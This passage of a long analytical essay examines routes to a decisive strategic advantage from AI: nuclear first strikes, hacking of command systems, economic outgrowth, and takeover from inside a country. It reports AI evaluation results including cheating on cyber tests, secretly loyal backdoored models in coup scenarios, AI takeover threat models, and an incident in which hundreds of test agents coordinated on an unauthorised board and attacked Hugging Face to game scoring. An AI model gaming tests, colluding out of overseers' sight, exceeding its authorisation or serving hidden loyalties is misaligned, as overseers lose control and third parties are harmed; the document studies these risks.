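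The company accounts Pimpale uses also support a tenfold cost cut less well than he suggests. At two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research and development takes 28 to 48 per cent of spending, administration and sales 21 to 22 per cent, and production and launch the remaining 31 to 51 per cent. If AI made everything except production and launch free, costs would fall by a factor of two to three. To reach ten, production and launch would also have to become 68 to 80 per cent cheaper. Pimpale argues that cheaper engineering would bring some of this reduction, because components are expensive mainly due to the engineering and testing behind them. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000 but may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of parts. His argument is plausible for electronics made in small numbers, but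 much less so for propellant and launch sites.

He envisages tens of thousands of interceptors already in orbit. Rivals would see them being launched and could build more missiles, attack the interceptors or avoid them. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that supposedly travels thousands of miles, and a desperate government might try to smuggle a bomb into a port.

### Hacking the chain of command

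An attacker might block the order to fire the weapons rather than attack the weapons themselves. The American command system has more than 150 parts, including warning satellites, radars and mobile command posts. AI could help track some command posts, but others are aircraft or bunkers up to 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct nuclear hit. Winter-Levy considers hacking the most plausible way for AI to help disrupt command systems, and also the hardest to assess. Hacking would also skip most of the production step.

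The clearest public measurements of AI hacking come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. Its main exercise, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from first scouting to complete control. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that this Anthropic model was the first to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. It could not finish a second exercise, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial control equipment.

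A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave results for a newer version of the same model. It completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10. AISI also measures shorter hacking tasks by how long they take a human, and tracks the length of task that models can complete with 80 per cent reliability. In February it had estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months, or growing nearly sixfold a year, and both new models exceeded that trend.

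These networks were small and had no one defending them. The models started with access to them and faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore says it cannot tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. In July, AISI reported that its simulated networks still had no active defenders. It also found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations that month, which is another reason to be cautious about raw success counts.

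Tests on real products give mixed results. The security company Irregular gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 226 challenges involving current software and hardware. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of them, up from 34 for an earlier OpenAI model, but it solved none in the hardest category and did not successfully attack any fully hardened target. However, Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that OpenAI found Astra broke a hardened kernel, the core of an operating system, within 12 hours. That was a local attack, which gives more power to someone who already has access to the machine.

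Attacking nuclear command networks would be much harder. The attacker would have to get in, remain unnoticed until the chosen time and then disable several separate systems together, some of which may not be digital. No published test comes close to measuring this ability. The results do show that attacking skill is growing over months, and a military with old equipment may take far longer to find and fix its weaknesses, even with AI to help.

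Even a successful attack on nuclear command might only delay retaliation. British submarine commanders carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, to open if they conclude that the country has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system known as Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation automatically if its leaders were dead. An attacker would therefore have to use any delay to destroy the weapons themselves, which brings back the problem of finding them.

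### New weapons

More accurate missiles could make a first strike easier and less horrifying. Pimpale argues that a missile that lands within a few metres of a silo could use a much smaller warhead and cause little fallout. He estimates that such a strike might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, a death toll within the range of those in wars that governments have been willing to start. Submarines could also fire missiles on a low, flat path that covers 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes, which would give the victim less time to *launch on warning* (fire its own missiles before the incoming ones land).

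One surviving submarine could kill millions in reply, so the death toll would depend on whether every part of a first strike worked. AI could speed up the design of missile guidance systems and simulate missile flights, but engineers would still have to test the missiles and the armed forces would have to install them. *Preserving security* notes that even modest changes to American warheads typically take a decade.

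Pruet and colleagues list other advances that could unsettle deterrence, including coatings that hide aircraft from radar, batteries that keep drones running longer and methods of breaking codes. Code-breaking is mathematics, so unlike the others it could be put to use almost at once. AI might also invent an entirely new kind of weapon. Nobody knows how long that would take to build, but somebody would still have to build and test it if it were a physical weapon.

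### Certainty without a rehearsal

Winter-Levy and Lalwani's main argument applies to all these routes. An attacker must be nearly certain of destroying everything at once, and it cannot practise on the real target. A rough calculation shows how demanding this is. Suppose a rival has 10 submarines at sea and 100 launchers on the road, and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the chance of destroying them all is:

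0.99^110 ≈ 0.33, or one in three

To be 99 per cent sure of succeeding against every weapon, the attacker would need a success rate of about 99.991 per cent against each one. In reality the chances would not be independent, because a single deception that fooled the software could hide many launchers at once. The attacker's own estimate would not show that this had happened.

An attacker can rehearse only some parts of the plan. A navy can track submarines for months in peacetime and check its predictions against the ones that return to port, but it cannot practise sinking them all within the same few minutes. Malware is also hard to test, because a trial on a real command network could look like the start of an attack, and a replica is only as accurate as the intelligence behind it. Lalwani asks whether a president who was told that an AI system had located every Chinese nuclear weapon would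 believe it and risk the country by acting on it.

Some strategists think a state could gain an advantage without being nearly certain of destroying all of a rival's nuclear weapons. Supporters of *damage limitation*, long part of official American policy, see a great difference between losing two cities and losing twenty. They also think a state able to destroy most of a rival's weapons could make more believable threats. If they are right, AI could give a state considerable coercive power well before it made a perfect strike possible. Most academic specialists disagree, since even a tenth of Russia's or China's arsenal would devastate the United States. I think the number of surviving warheads needed to deter an attack is more a political judgement than a technical one, because five might deter a cautious leader but not a reckless one.

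The strongest reply to Winter-Levy and Lalwani is that takeoff could be fast. If it lasted only weeks or months, rivals might have no time to put up netting or patch their networks, and much better simulations might partly make up for an attacker's lack of rehearsals. Winter-Levy accepts that dangerous windows could open whenever advances in AI produce military advantages faster than rivals adapt. Rivals have been slow to adapt before. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was at times very good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. Even then, it never came close to being able to destroy the whole Soviet arsenal.

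Winter-Levy still expects testing, military doctrine and bureaucracy to lag behind any overnight breakthrough. Simulation would help with only some of this. It can predict how a known missile will fly, but it cannot reveal a launcher that nobody has data on. Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, argues that some of these search problems may be beyond the computing power of even very advanced AI, though Winter-Levy does not go that far. How much a fast takeoff would change therefore depends partly on whether a leader would trust an AI system's assurances that no one had been able to check.

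Rivals' responses create new dangers. Missile trucks that drive faster have more accidents, and a government that fears losing contact with its forces may let junior officers decide when to fire. *Preserving security* recommends preparing many different ways to retaliate, so that no single discovery can defeat them all, but warns that this could start an arms race. Pimpale adds that a country behind in AI might pay more for each new silo than the leading country pays to defeat it.

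### The slowest steps

Because every part of a first strike must be ready on the same day, the slowest part sets the pace:

minimum conversion time = time to field the slowest essential part + time to test the parts together

Better image analysis and hacking tools could be ready within months, but they would not be enough against a country with submarines at sea. The attacker would also have to track and sink every submarine, which takes sensors, drones and weapons across the oceans, or intercept the missiles from those it missed, which takes a very large missile defence. The minimum time needed to defeat deterrence by military means therefore depends on how quickly the attacker could manufacture and deploy equipment on a huge scale, then test the whole system.

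Neither Pimpale nor Winter-Levy estimates how long it would take to defeat nuclear deterrence after a breakthrough. The eleven years for the first Columbia submarine are a poor guide to how quickly a government in a hurry could act with cheap AI engineers. But as long as factories, rocket launches and sea trials run at close to their present speed, it would probably take years, even if AI improves within weeks.

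The main exception is hardware already in place. The United States is pursuing radar satellites and Golden Dome, a missile defence that would put interceptors in space. If a country had finished such systems before the breakthrough and lacked only the software to make them effective, the time needed to turn the breakthrough into a strategic advantage could shrink from years to months. Rivals would know about the satellites but might not detect the new software.

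## Could one country outgrow the rest of the world without a war?

A country that could not disarm its rivals might still become rich enough to dominate them without attacking anyone. Tom Davidson examines this possibility in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research group that studies how to prepare for advanced AI. He calls his conclusions tentative and sets aside whether rivals would use force to stop the leader.

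### Growth that speeds up

National economies have recently doubled in size roughly every 30 years. When two economies grow at the same steady percentage rate, the ratio of their sizes stays the same. If the American economy is eight times the size of Britain's today and both grow at the same rate, it will still be eight times as large in a century.

Davidson expects this to change with artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI and robots that can do essentially all human work, physical and mental. Today a country can use its output to build more machines but not more workers. With AGI it could build workers too, and they would produce more output, which it could use to build still more. Growth would become superexponential, meaning the percentage rate would rise over time. Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much.

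He illustrates the idea with this equation:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is the number of years that have passed, and k sets how strongly output feeds back into growth. At any moment the economy grows at a yearly rate of k times its current output, so larger economies grow faster. Suppose two countries start with outputs of 2 and 1, and k is 0.01 per year. They begin by growing at 2 per cent and 1 per cent. After 40 years their outputs are:

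- leader: 2 / (1 − 0.01 × 2 × 40) = 2 / 0.2 = 10
- follower: 1 / (1 − 0.01 × 1 × 40) = 1 / 0.6 ≈ 1.67

The leader's output has grown from twice the follower's to six times the follower's, and nine years later it is about 51 times the follower's. The equation makes the leader's output infinite in year 50, which is impossible, so the equation can only describe growth before a shortage of energy, materials or new ideas slows it down.

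The follower stays 50 years behind throughout, but the same lead in time becomes a larger lead in size, as in a fast takeoff. In Davidson's more realistic case, one economy is 50 per cent larger than another and both grow at 3 per cent a year, which puts the larger one 14 years ahead. If both eventually double every two years, those 14 years contain seven doublings, and the leader is 128 times as large.

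### Trade and the 50 per cent threshold

The equation treats each country as growing entirely by its own efforts. But countries trade, and Davidson accepts that a group of countries trading freely would grow like a single large economy. The United States produces about 25 per cent of world output. If it cut itself off and everyone had the same AI, the countries that produce the other 75 per cent could trade among themselves and outgrow it.

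A country or bloc would therefore need more than half of world output before it could outgrow the rest. Above that threshold, it would also have a strong bargaining position, because it could walk away from any deal that threatened its lead without losing share, which a smaller country or bloc could not do.

Davidson thinks a lead in AI could carry the United States past 50 per cent of world output. He points out that Britain's share rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900, from 1 per cent to 8 per cent. The American share is already 25 per cent and cannot rise eightfold, so he applies the increase to the ratio between the American economy and all the others. That ratio would rise from 1:3 to 8:3, giving the United States about 73 per cent of world output. The same calculation gives China, which starts at about 20 per cent, two-thirds.

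Britain is a weak precedent for one country outgrowing the rest of the world. Its share of world output took four centuries to rise to 8 per cent, which shows that an early industrial economy can grow faster than the average, but not that it can outproduce all other countries combined. However, by Davidson's figures, a bloc of the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia would already produce about 50.5 per cent of world output, though it would fall below half without Australia.

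No country or bloc makes everything it needs. Advanced chips depend on specialised work in many countries, including machines that only the Dutch company ASML can make. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third. A leader with 60 per cent of world output would still have that share afterwards, and if its economy doubled every year, it would recover in about 19 months. He thinks a leader would be more likely to cut its ties gradually, or to use the threat of cutting them to get better terms.

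The result depends on the assumption that both sides lose equally. If the leader's output fell to a third of its previous level while everyone else's fell only to two-thirds, the leader's share would drop from 60 per cent to 43 per cent, and the others would outgrow it. Before making the threat, a leader would need to know which imports it could replace.

### Why the leader would have to block diffusion

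Davidson considers the spread of technology a much more serious problem for his argument. Japan, South Korea and China grew faster than the United States for decades partly because they could adopt technologies that others had already developed. Similarly, in AI, the Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training methods. When OpenAI announced o1, an earlier model that reasoned at length before answering, even a published graph of its performance helped others reproduce it. A leading country would find it even harder to keep a robot's design secret, because any buyer could take the robot apart.

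The leader's companies would also spread its technology. AI can supply abundant advice and design work, but most of the world's factories, mines and workers are outside the United States. Suppose an American company's AI shows a German manufacturer how to build advanced robots with its existing machines. Both companies profit, but the robots are in Germany, where they can build the next generation of robots. If several American companies compete to sell this service, the price falls and the German manufacturer may keep most of the gain.

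Each sale makes the United States richer but reduces its future share of world output. The company making the sale gets the profit and bears almost none of the loss, so it has no reason to refuse. Davidson therefore concludes that a leader could outgrow the rest of the world only through a large and well-coordinated effort to block diffusion. The government would have to forbid thousands of profitable deals, some of them with friendly democracies, and American companies might lose the business to Chinese competitors.

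Davidson thinks two kinds of leader might make the effort to stop technology from spreading. A small group that had seized power with the help of obedient AI could order it. A bloc of American allies might do it to stay ahead of authoritarian states, and export controls on AI chips are already a step in that direction. Davidson is very unsure how fast technology would spread after AGI or how much effort it would take to stop the spread.

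A bloc might also hesitate because of the precedent it would set. Imagine 100 people with equal shares of the economy. If 51 of them trade only with one another, they can outgrow the other 49. But then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the first group, or might prefer a verifiable agreement to limit everyone's growth. Davidson doubts that the danger would deter everyone. Members who share an ideology may trust one another not to split, and a national government can stop part of its own country from breaking away. The second point is weaker for an alliance, which has no government above its members.

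### A small country six months ahead

In a public exchange with Davidson, Kokotajlo disagreed with him about diffusion, arguing that imitation, like leaks, would be too slow. If AI made one country's technology advance 100 times faster than normal, foreign engineers would still need months or years to take a new product apart and learn to make it, and by then it would be obsolete. Foreign agents would also have fewer people to recruit if AI systems did all the sensitive research. He concluded that even a country as small as Israel might outgrow the rest of the world from a six-month lead if nobody attacked it or cut off its trade.

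Davidson replied that foreign engineers would have AI too. He argued that copying should speed up at least as much as inventing, since the copier starts with clues. Kokotajlo agreed that this would be true if both sides had equally good AI, but he expected the followers to get such AI too late. Davidson then estimated that in a takeoff as fast as the one Kokotajlo expected, a six-month lead might be like having 1,000 times as many researchers, who were also much smarter and thought four times as fast. He conceded that a German company using Chinese AI might be unable to keep up in that case.

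Davidson and Kokotajlo still disagreed about how fast the leader could build things. Davidson expects the rapid improvement in AI software to level off eventually, and followers to have AI about as good as the leader's soon after. If building a robot economy then took many more years, the followers would have time to catch up. Kokotajlo expects the robot economy to grow while the software is still improving rapidly, so that by the time the followers have good AI, the leader already owns more than half of the factories and machines that matter for further growth.

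A rough calculation shows how fast the leader would have to build. Suppose a small country starts with 0.5 per cent of the world's physical capital (its factories, machines, buildings and so on). To own more than everyone else, it has to double its stock 7.6 times, even if the rest of the world builds nothing:

99.5 / 0.5 = 199 ≈ 2^7.6

To finish in six months, it would have to double its stock every 24 days. MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates from current manufacturing rates that output could double every few years or even months. Davidson guessed that doubling would take about one year just after AGI, for a total of 7.6 years. He later decided that faster doubling was more plausible, because the leader's AI would keep improving well beyond AGI before rivals caught up.

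The calculation somewhat understates Kokotajlo's case, because he counts capital by its usefulness for further growth. An old office block adds nothing to a robot economy, so the leading country has to overtake less than 99.5 per cent of all capital. It could also sell software and medicines abroad and spend the money on raw materials. Even so, it would have to build far faster than any industry has, while still depending on foreign suppliers.

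Those suppliers would have some bargaining power. Davidson pointed out that ASML could refuse a bad offer, wait six months and work with the runner-up instead. Kokotajlo thought the leader could hack the company, buy it or hire away its suppliers. Davidson answered that much of what ASML knows is in its employees' heads or on computers with no internet connection, and that replacing its machines would take many months even with superhuman help. Kokotajlo conceded that the United States would probably catch up with Israel quickly if it had more than ten times as much compute. His argument works better for a large country, or for a small one that can delay its rivals.

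The Forethought essay applies similar arithmetic to a company. Davidson supposes that a company with a monopoly on the best AI acquires $1 trillion of physical capital and has nine months before a competitor catches up. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion. If the company's capital doubled every month, it would end up with $512 trillion:

$1 trillion × 2^9 = $512 trillion

A company would find it easier than a country would to refuse deals that spread its technology. But it would have to build most of the world's industry on land that governments control, and those governments would have strong reasons to stop it. Davidson considers it unlikely but surprisingly plausible that a company could outgrow the rest of the world.

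### From wealth to dominance

Even a country that completely outgrew the rest of the world would not necessarily control it. Winter-Levy objected that wealth alone does not overcome nuclear deterrence. Davidson agreed that his essay had overlooked this, but he replied that a country with such a large economic lead would probably also develop the technology to remove its rivals' ability to retaliate.

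In his reply, the economic route leads back to the military one, but rapid growth would speed up the slowest step, producing equipment. An economy that doubled every year would be about 30 times larger after five years and could afford far more sensors and interceptors than any country can today. Rivals would see the growth in trade figures and satellite images long before it finished, so they would have more warning than they would of a secret software breakthrough, and they might decide to attack while they still could.

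### Claiming what nobody owns

A country might also grow by taking resources that belong to no one. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so an economy that could collect even a small part of the rest would have far more energy than humanity uses now. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a leading country could also build solar farms on the high seas, buy up deposits of rare minerals before others knew their value, or file patents on an unprecedented scale.

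Davidson separates two possible effects of such claims. The first is that they could make a temporary lead permanent. Suppose the leader has 90 per cent of world output because its technology is better. Technology cannot improve forever, so the followers will eventually catch up. But if the leader uses its advantage to take 90 per cent of the solar system's energy, the followers will still be poor when their technology is just as good.

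Claiming new resources could also make a country dominant, but only if the race for them strongly favoured the first to arrive. If a country with 60 per cent of world output took 60 per cent of the new resources, its share would stay the same. Davidson leaves open whether it could take more than 90 per cent. Early arrivals might occupy the best sites and use the energy they collect there to build more equipment. But other countries would know what was at stake, and could try to claim their own share or threaten the leader's launch sites while it still depended on them.

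The 1967 Outer Space Treaty bars states from claiming territory in space, but governments disagree about whether it also bars them from taking resources. A leader could therefore occupy a great deal before governments agreed that it had broken a rule. This route would be slow at first, because the leader would have to launch the first factories from Earth, but it may be the hardest to reverse, so governments would have to settle the rules before any country could ignore them.

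### A model of two blocs

Davidson does not say how strong diffusion would have to be to cancel out a lead. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for RAND, built a model of two competing economies to find out when a head start fades and when it grows. The model follows the gaps between leader and follower in the quality of their AI, in how widely they use it and in the hardware they have to run it. The equation for AI quality is roughly:

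yearly change in quality gap = head start + λ × quality gap + β × use gap

The number λ is negative if copying closes the gap, and positive if better AI speeds up AI research by more than copying can offset. The number β measures how much wide use improves AI, for instance through the data users generate. The use gap has a similar equation, with its own λ and a number ρ that measures how much improvements in AI encourage wider use.

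A lead can grow even if both gaps would shrink on their own. As long as hardware is plentiful, this happens when:

β × ρ > λ(quality) × λ(use)

In one of Sytsma's examples, both gaps would shrink by about 20 per cent a year without feedback, so the right-hand side is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The feedback strengths, β and ρ, are both 0.9, so the left-hand side is 0.81 and the lead grows. In another example, the gaps would shrink by 25 per cent a year, so the right-hand side is 0.0625. The feedback is very weak, so the left-hand side is 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 and the lead disappears. When hardware is scarce, a different loop can take over, in which the leader spends its extra income on chips and data centres, uses more AI and earns still more.

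Sytsma ran the model with 4,000 combinations of assumptions and head starts of three months to two years. In about a fifth of the runs, the two economies converged. In 39 to 62 per cent of runs, depending on the length of the head start and how quickly investment responded, the leader's income reached at least 100 times the follower's within 20 years. In the rest, the lead was growing, but after 20 years the leader was on average only about 30 per cent richer.

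These percentages are not probabilities, and Sytsma does not present them as forecasts. He drew λ for AI quality evenly from a range of −0.30 to 0.50, so five-eighths of the draws were positive. In his model a positive value always makes the lead grow. Most of the runs were therefore certain to diverge before he had chosen any other number. The top of the range comes from this estimate:

0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 ≈ 0.53

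Here 1.4 is the current yearly growth rate of AI software progress, on a logarithmic scale, and automated research quadruples it. Sytsma assumes that half of this progress matters for overall quality, and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader after copying. Davidson and Kokotajlo disagree about that last share. The model calculates what would follow if a leader could keep some of its gains, but it doesn't test whether a leader could keep them.

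The simulations are more useful for comparing the ways a lead might grow. Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 96 per cent had a positive λ, and in almost all the others the gap came from reinvestment in hardware. Sytsma's shorter article, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives a median time to a hundredfold gap of about 10 years when AI speeds up its own improvement and 14.5 years when it does not. The fastest runs took three years.

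Sytsma also tested policies the follower could adopt once the leader was five times as rich. "Denial" restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and slows its construction of hardware. "Containment" keeps the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. The table gives the share of runs in which the strongest version of each policy prevented a hundredfold gap within 20 years.

| Policy | AI speeds up its own improvement | AI does not |
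|---|---|---|
| Denial | 12% | 93% |
| Containment | 1% | 19% |

Acting earlier helped the follower. When AI was speeding up its own improvement, strong denial succeeded about a quarter of the time if it began while the gap was still small. But a small gap looks much the same whether it is about to close or widen rapidly, so a government would have to impose costly restrictions before it knew it needed them.

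The model also leaves out many things that could change the result. It assumes that AI can fully replace human workers and stays under control. It includes no third countries or alliances and almost no trade, though Davidson's argument depends on trade. It measures income rather than military power. Sytsma found that a country could still gain a lasting lead if AI replaced workers only imperfectly, but he did not test what would happen if the follower found allies.

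### Slow adoption as a brake

All these arguments assume that a country with better AI can quickly put it to work. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, dispute this in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that even after a method has been invented and turned into useful products, those products spread slowly through the economy because people and organisations have to change how they work. Factories gained little from electricity until their owners redesigned them around it, decades after the first power stations opened.

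*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, makes a similar point about rivalry between the United States and China. A state that built AGI would gain wealth or influence only after applying it to valuable tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives, and in some cases this might not work.

Sytsma collected figures that suggest how long adoption might take. Smartphones took four years to spread from 10 per cent of people to 50 per cent, even though no one had to redesign a factory to use them. A new chip plant takes two and a half to six and a half years to build, and a data centre takes about one to five and a half. If the leading country is only six months ahead, its rivals could have the same AI before most of its own companies have learned to use it. Slow adoption therefore lengthens conversion time even if no one agrees on a policy.

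It would not protect rivals in every case. Followers have to adopt the technology too, so a country that reorganises quickly could gain on one that invented more. Sytsma's article suggests that China's ability to build and deploy on a large scale might give it an advantage even without the best models. Governments could also spend much more than they do now. In late 2025, worldwide spending on cloud computing was about $410 billion a year, or roughly 0.4 per cent of world output. A country that treated AI as a wartime priority might spend 10 per cent of its income on hardware.

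The historical evidence for slow adoption comes from technologies that needed people to operate them. People had to redesign factories around electric motors, for example. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that sufficiently capable AI and robots could build new factories without waiting for existing companies to change. They accept that people would have to build the first advanced robots, so growth would start fairly gradually and speed up later. Rivals would then have the most time to respond at the beginning, when the leader's economy still looked fairly ordinary.

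## Could an AI system or a small group take power from inside a country?

The military and economic routes to dominance are slow because the leader has to manufacture so much equipment. Taking over a government from inside requires very little manufacturing, because the army, the tax offices and the nuclear weapons already exist. The people who run them are used to following orders, so a usurper only has to change who gives the orders.

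An attempt to take power from inside a country can move very quickly. In August 1991 a group of senior Soviet officials confined President Gorbachev to his holiday home and had tanks in Moscow by the next day. The plotters had formal command of everything they needed, but the coup collapsed on its third day because a KGB commando unit would not storm the Russian parliament and many army officers hesitated.

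If AI systems did those subordinates' work, the conversion time could shrink to days. Deploying the systems would take much longer, but governments would do most of that themselves, in public and for ordinary reasons such as saving money. Observers would see an army modernising and might never find an obvious moment to object.

Control of one country is not a decisive strategic advantage. A dictator of Belgium, for example, would face the same nuclear powers that its elected government faces now. The danger is greatest in a country that already leads in AI, because whoever seized its government would inherit the lead and might use it more freely. The new ruler could forbid foreign sales that would help other economies catch up, or order a disarming strike without answering to voters who might have objected.

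### An AI system that takes power for itself

Sotala argued in the 2016 essay *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* that a fast takeoff would be sufficient but not necessary for an AI to overpower humanity. Many writers had assumed that an AI could do this only after a fast takeoff had made it better than people at everything. Sotala argued that the AI would need only one offensive ability that beat the matching human defence, plus enough practical skill to survive afterwards. Sotala's example is an AI that can overwhelm all defences against biological weapons and is moderately good at logistics and production, but could be unremarkable at everything else.

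An AI system or a small group might need only a small edge to take power if attack is easier than defence. Sotala cites the security expert Bruce Schneier, who says that attackers adopt new technology sooner than police forces and other institutions, and that defenders have to stop every attack because a single success is enough for the attacker. Schneier adds that society has mostly won anyway, because criminals cannot do enough damage to destroy it. Sotala's argument therefore depends on whether AI would increase the damage one attacker can do faster than it would improve defences. In a slow takeoff, the defenders would have AI nearly as good as the attacker's. The attacker's edge would matter most where defences take a long time to put in place, as when health services have to make a new vaccine and deliver it to billions of people.

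How capable the AI has to be also depends on its goals. An AI that valued the people now alive would need to be more capable than one that was indifferent to them and could use crude, destructive methods, because it is harder to take over without killing many people. Any AI that depends on human-operated power stations also has a reason not to kill the people who operate them. Sotala allows that an AI might still attack without being sure that it could rebuild, if it expected people to shut it down. A reader of the essay pointed out that an AI's dependence on people will protect them less as automation increases, because machines will need fewer people to run them and an AI will have more systems to hack.

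If people handed power to an AI, it would not have to rebuild anything. *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (Sotala, 2016) describes how this could happen gradually. As AI systems make up more of the economy, the incentives to develop them and to give them control grow. No single decision has to be reckless, because each company or ministry may only be keeping up with others that have already automated. Sotala notes that a system that had gained a lot of power this way might later find a much faster way to gain more.

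An AI with only what Sotala calls a major strategic advantage could still cause a catastrophe. If it acted too early, it might fail to take over but still kill hundreds of millions of people. Or it might not want to rule the world, only to act more freely and protect itself from stronger AI systems. According to the publisher's summary of Sotala's *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, the abilities that create such risks could emerge at any point between today's specialised systems and superintelligence. Governments could therefore act in time to stop an AI from dominating the world but too late to prevent a catastrophe.

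### A small group that uses AI to take power

People might also use AI to take power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that sufficiently advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, stage a coup in an established democracy.

The simplest way would be to replace the people whose cooperation a ruler needs. Even a dictator depends on soldiers, police officers and clerks who could refuse. If a president or a general replaced them with AI systems loyal to one person, nobody would be left to refuse. The plot would also be easier to hide. If 500 people have to know about it in advance and each has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody does is:

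0.99^500 ≈ 0.007, or less than 1 per cent

With ten people, the chance is 0.99^10, or about 90 per cent. This calculation assumes that people decide independently, but many real officers wait to see which side is winning. Even so, a plot that needs so few people is much easier to keep secret.

Software alone would not be enough to take power. It can draft orders and monitor opponents, but a ruler will need people to patrol streets and guard buildings until robots can do it. An army may also take many years to replace its soldiers. Legislators can watch the early stages and write rules if the change takes decades, but if AI and robots improve so quickly that an army can automate within a year or two, the safeguard of needing human soldiers may be gone before anyone has agreed on a new one.

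A second danger is secret loyalty. The leader of an AI project could train its systems to behave normally, pass every security test and then obey that leader at a chosen moment. The armed forces might buy thousands of these systems without knowing whom they would obey in a crisis. The leader would not need to hold public office, unlike a president who replaces officials with obedient machines.

Faster AI research would make secret loyalties harder to find. If a developer replaced its models every few weeks instead of every year, testers would have less time to study each one. AI systems may also do more of the work of training their successors. A secretly loyal model could then pass on its loyalty, and fewer people might understand each new version.

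The third mechanism is exclusive access. A few officials or company executives might be the only people able to use the best AI for designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and hacking. They could use it to gain power step by step, perhaps legally at first, until they were strong enough to stage a coup. A company might give its leaders exclusive access by accident if it kept a dangerous model from the public but let them use it freely. In a fast takeoff, even a few months of such access could be enough to make a coup possible.

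The three mechanisms can reinforce one another. Someone with exclusive access to the best AI could use it to hide loyalties in military systems, and a general already replacing officers with AI might buy those systems without checking them.

The institutions that should stop a coup would speed up less than the technology. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* imagines the events of the past century happening ten times faster. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer a Soviet ultimatum. MacAskill and Moorhouse also imagine technology advancing as it did while everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. If technology advanced ten times faster, a court that took six months to decide whether a president may put AI in charge of a police force would rule after as much technological change as now happens in five years.

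Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's argument is mostly about AI systems that do not exist yet. Nobody has used AI to stage a coup of this kind, and an AI project employs many people who might notice a plot and report it. The argument is strongest if AI comes to do most of the work inside both the government and the AI companies, because few people would then be able to notice a plot.

A human plotter might also lose control of the AI. In the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter argued that the plotter has to trust the AI to seize power and cannot easily use other people to control it, which would make it very easy for an AI with its own goals to keep that power. If so, the safeguards against a human coup would also protect against an AI takeover.

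### What happened at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on computers by themselves). Without being asked, a large group of them organised an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two researchers from METR, which measures what AI can do, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimated that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack.

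Besides swapping tips, the agents worked on joint projects, dozens or hundreds at a time. One agent handed out tasks to others, which often passed parts of them on. Wijk and colleagues looked at 30 randomly chosen agents and found that 9 had at some point received work that could be traced to this coordinator. Some agents ran experiments that might make them fail their own tasks but would produce information for the group. Less than three days passed between the first message on the board and an attack by hundreds of agents.

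The agents had a much narrower aim than taking power. Many had tasks that could not be completed as intended because of a flaw in the test, and they were looking for another way to get a passing score. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers. At least one agent refused to join because it judged the plan malicious.

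The incident is good evidence that many AI agents can find one another, divide up work and break rules together without any person telling them to. This matters for safeguards that rely on keeping AI systems apart or on using some to watch others. The agents were trying to pass a test, and their activity declined after many of their runs ended, so the incident is not evidence that they wanted to rule anything. It also doesn't show that agents could coordinate as well against a government that was watching for them. To take control of a country, they would also have to gain and keep control of physical force, which this attack did not involve.

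In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the incident "a major warning shot" and adds that it might be the last. The investigator keeps this personal view about what could come next separate from the joint findings. The worry doesn't depend on the agents having had any ambition beyond a good score, because an AI with more dangerous goals could use the same ability to coordinate.

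### Slowing a takeover from inside

Governments could limit how fast AI replaces military and civilian staff. If AI replaced a tenth of the staff each year, the change would take ten years, and the United States would hold at least two presidential elections in that time. At a tenth each month, the change would take ten months and could be complete before the next election.

But a limit on the overall share of posts would be easy to get around. A country could keep 95 per cent of its soldiers human and still be vulnerable if the automated 5 per cent guarded the capital. The limit would have to apply to particular jobs, such as making arrests, counting votes and firing weapons. Governments would also be under constant pressure to loosen it as they saw rivals automate their armies. Keeping people in these jobs would offer little protection if they merely approved whatever an AI recommended.

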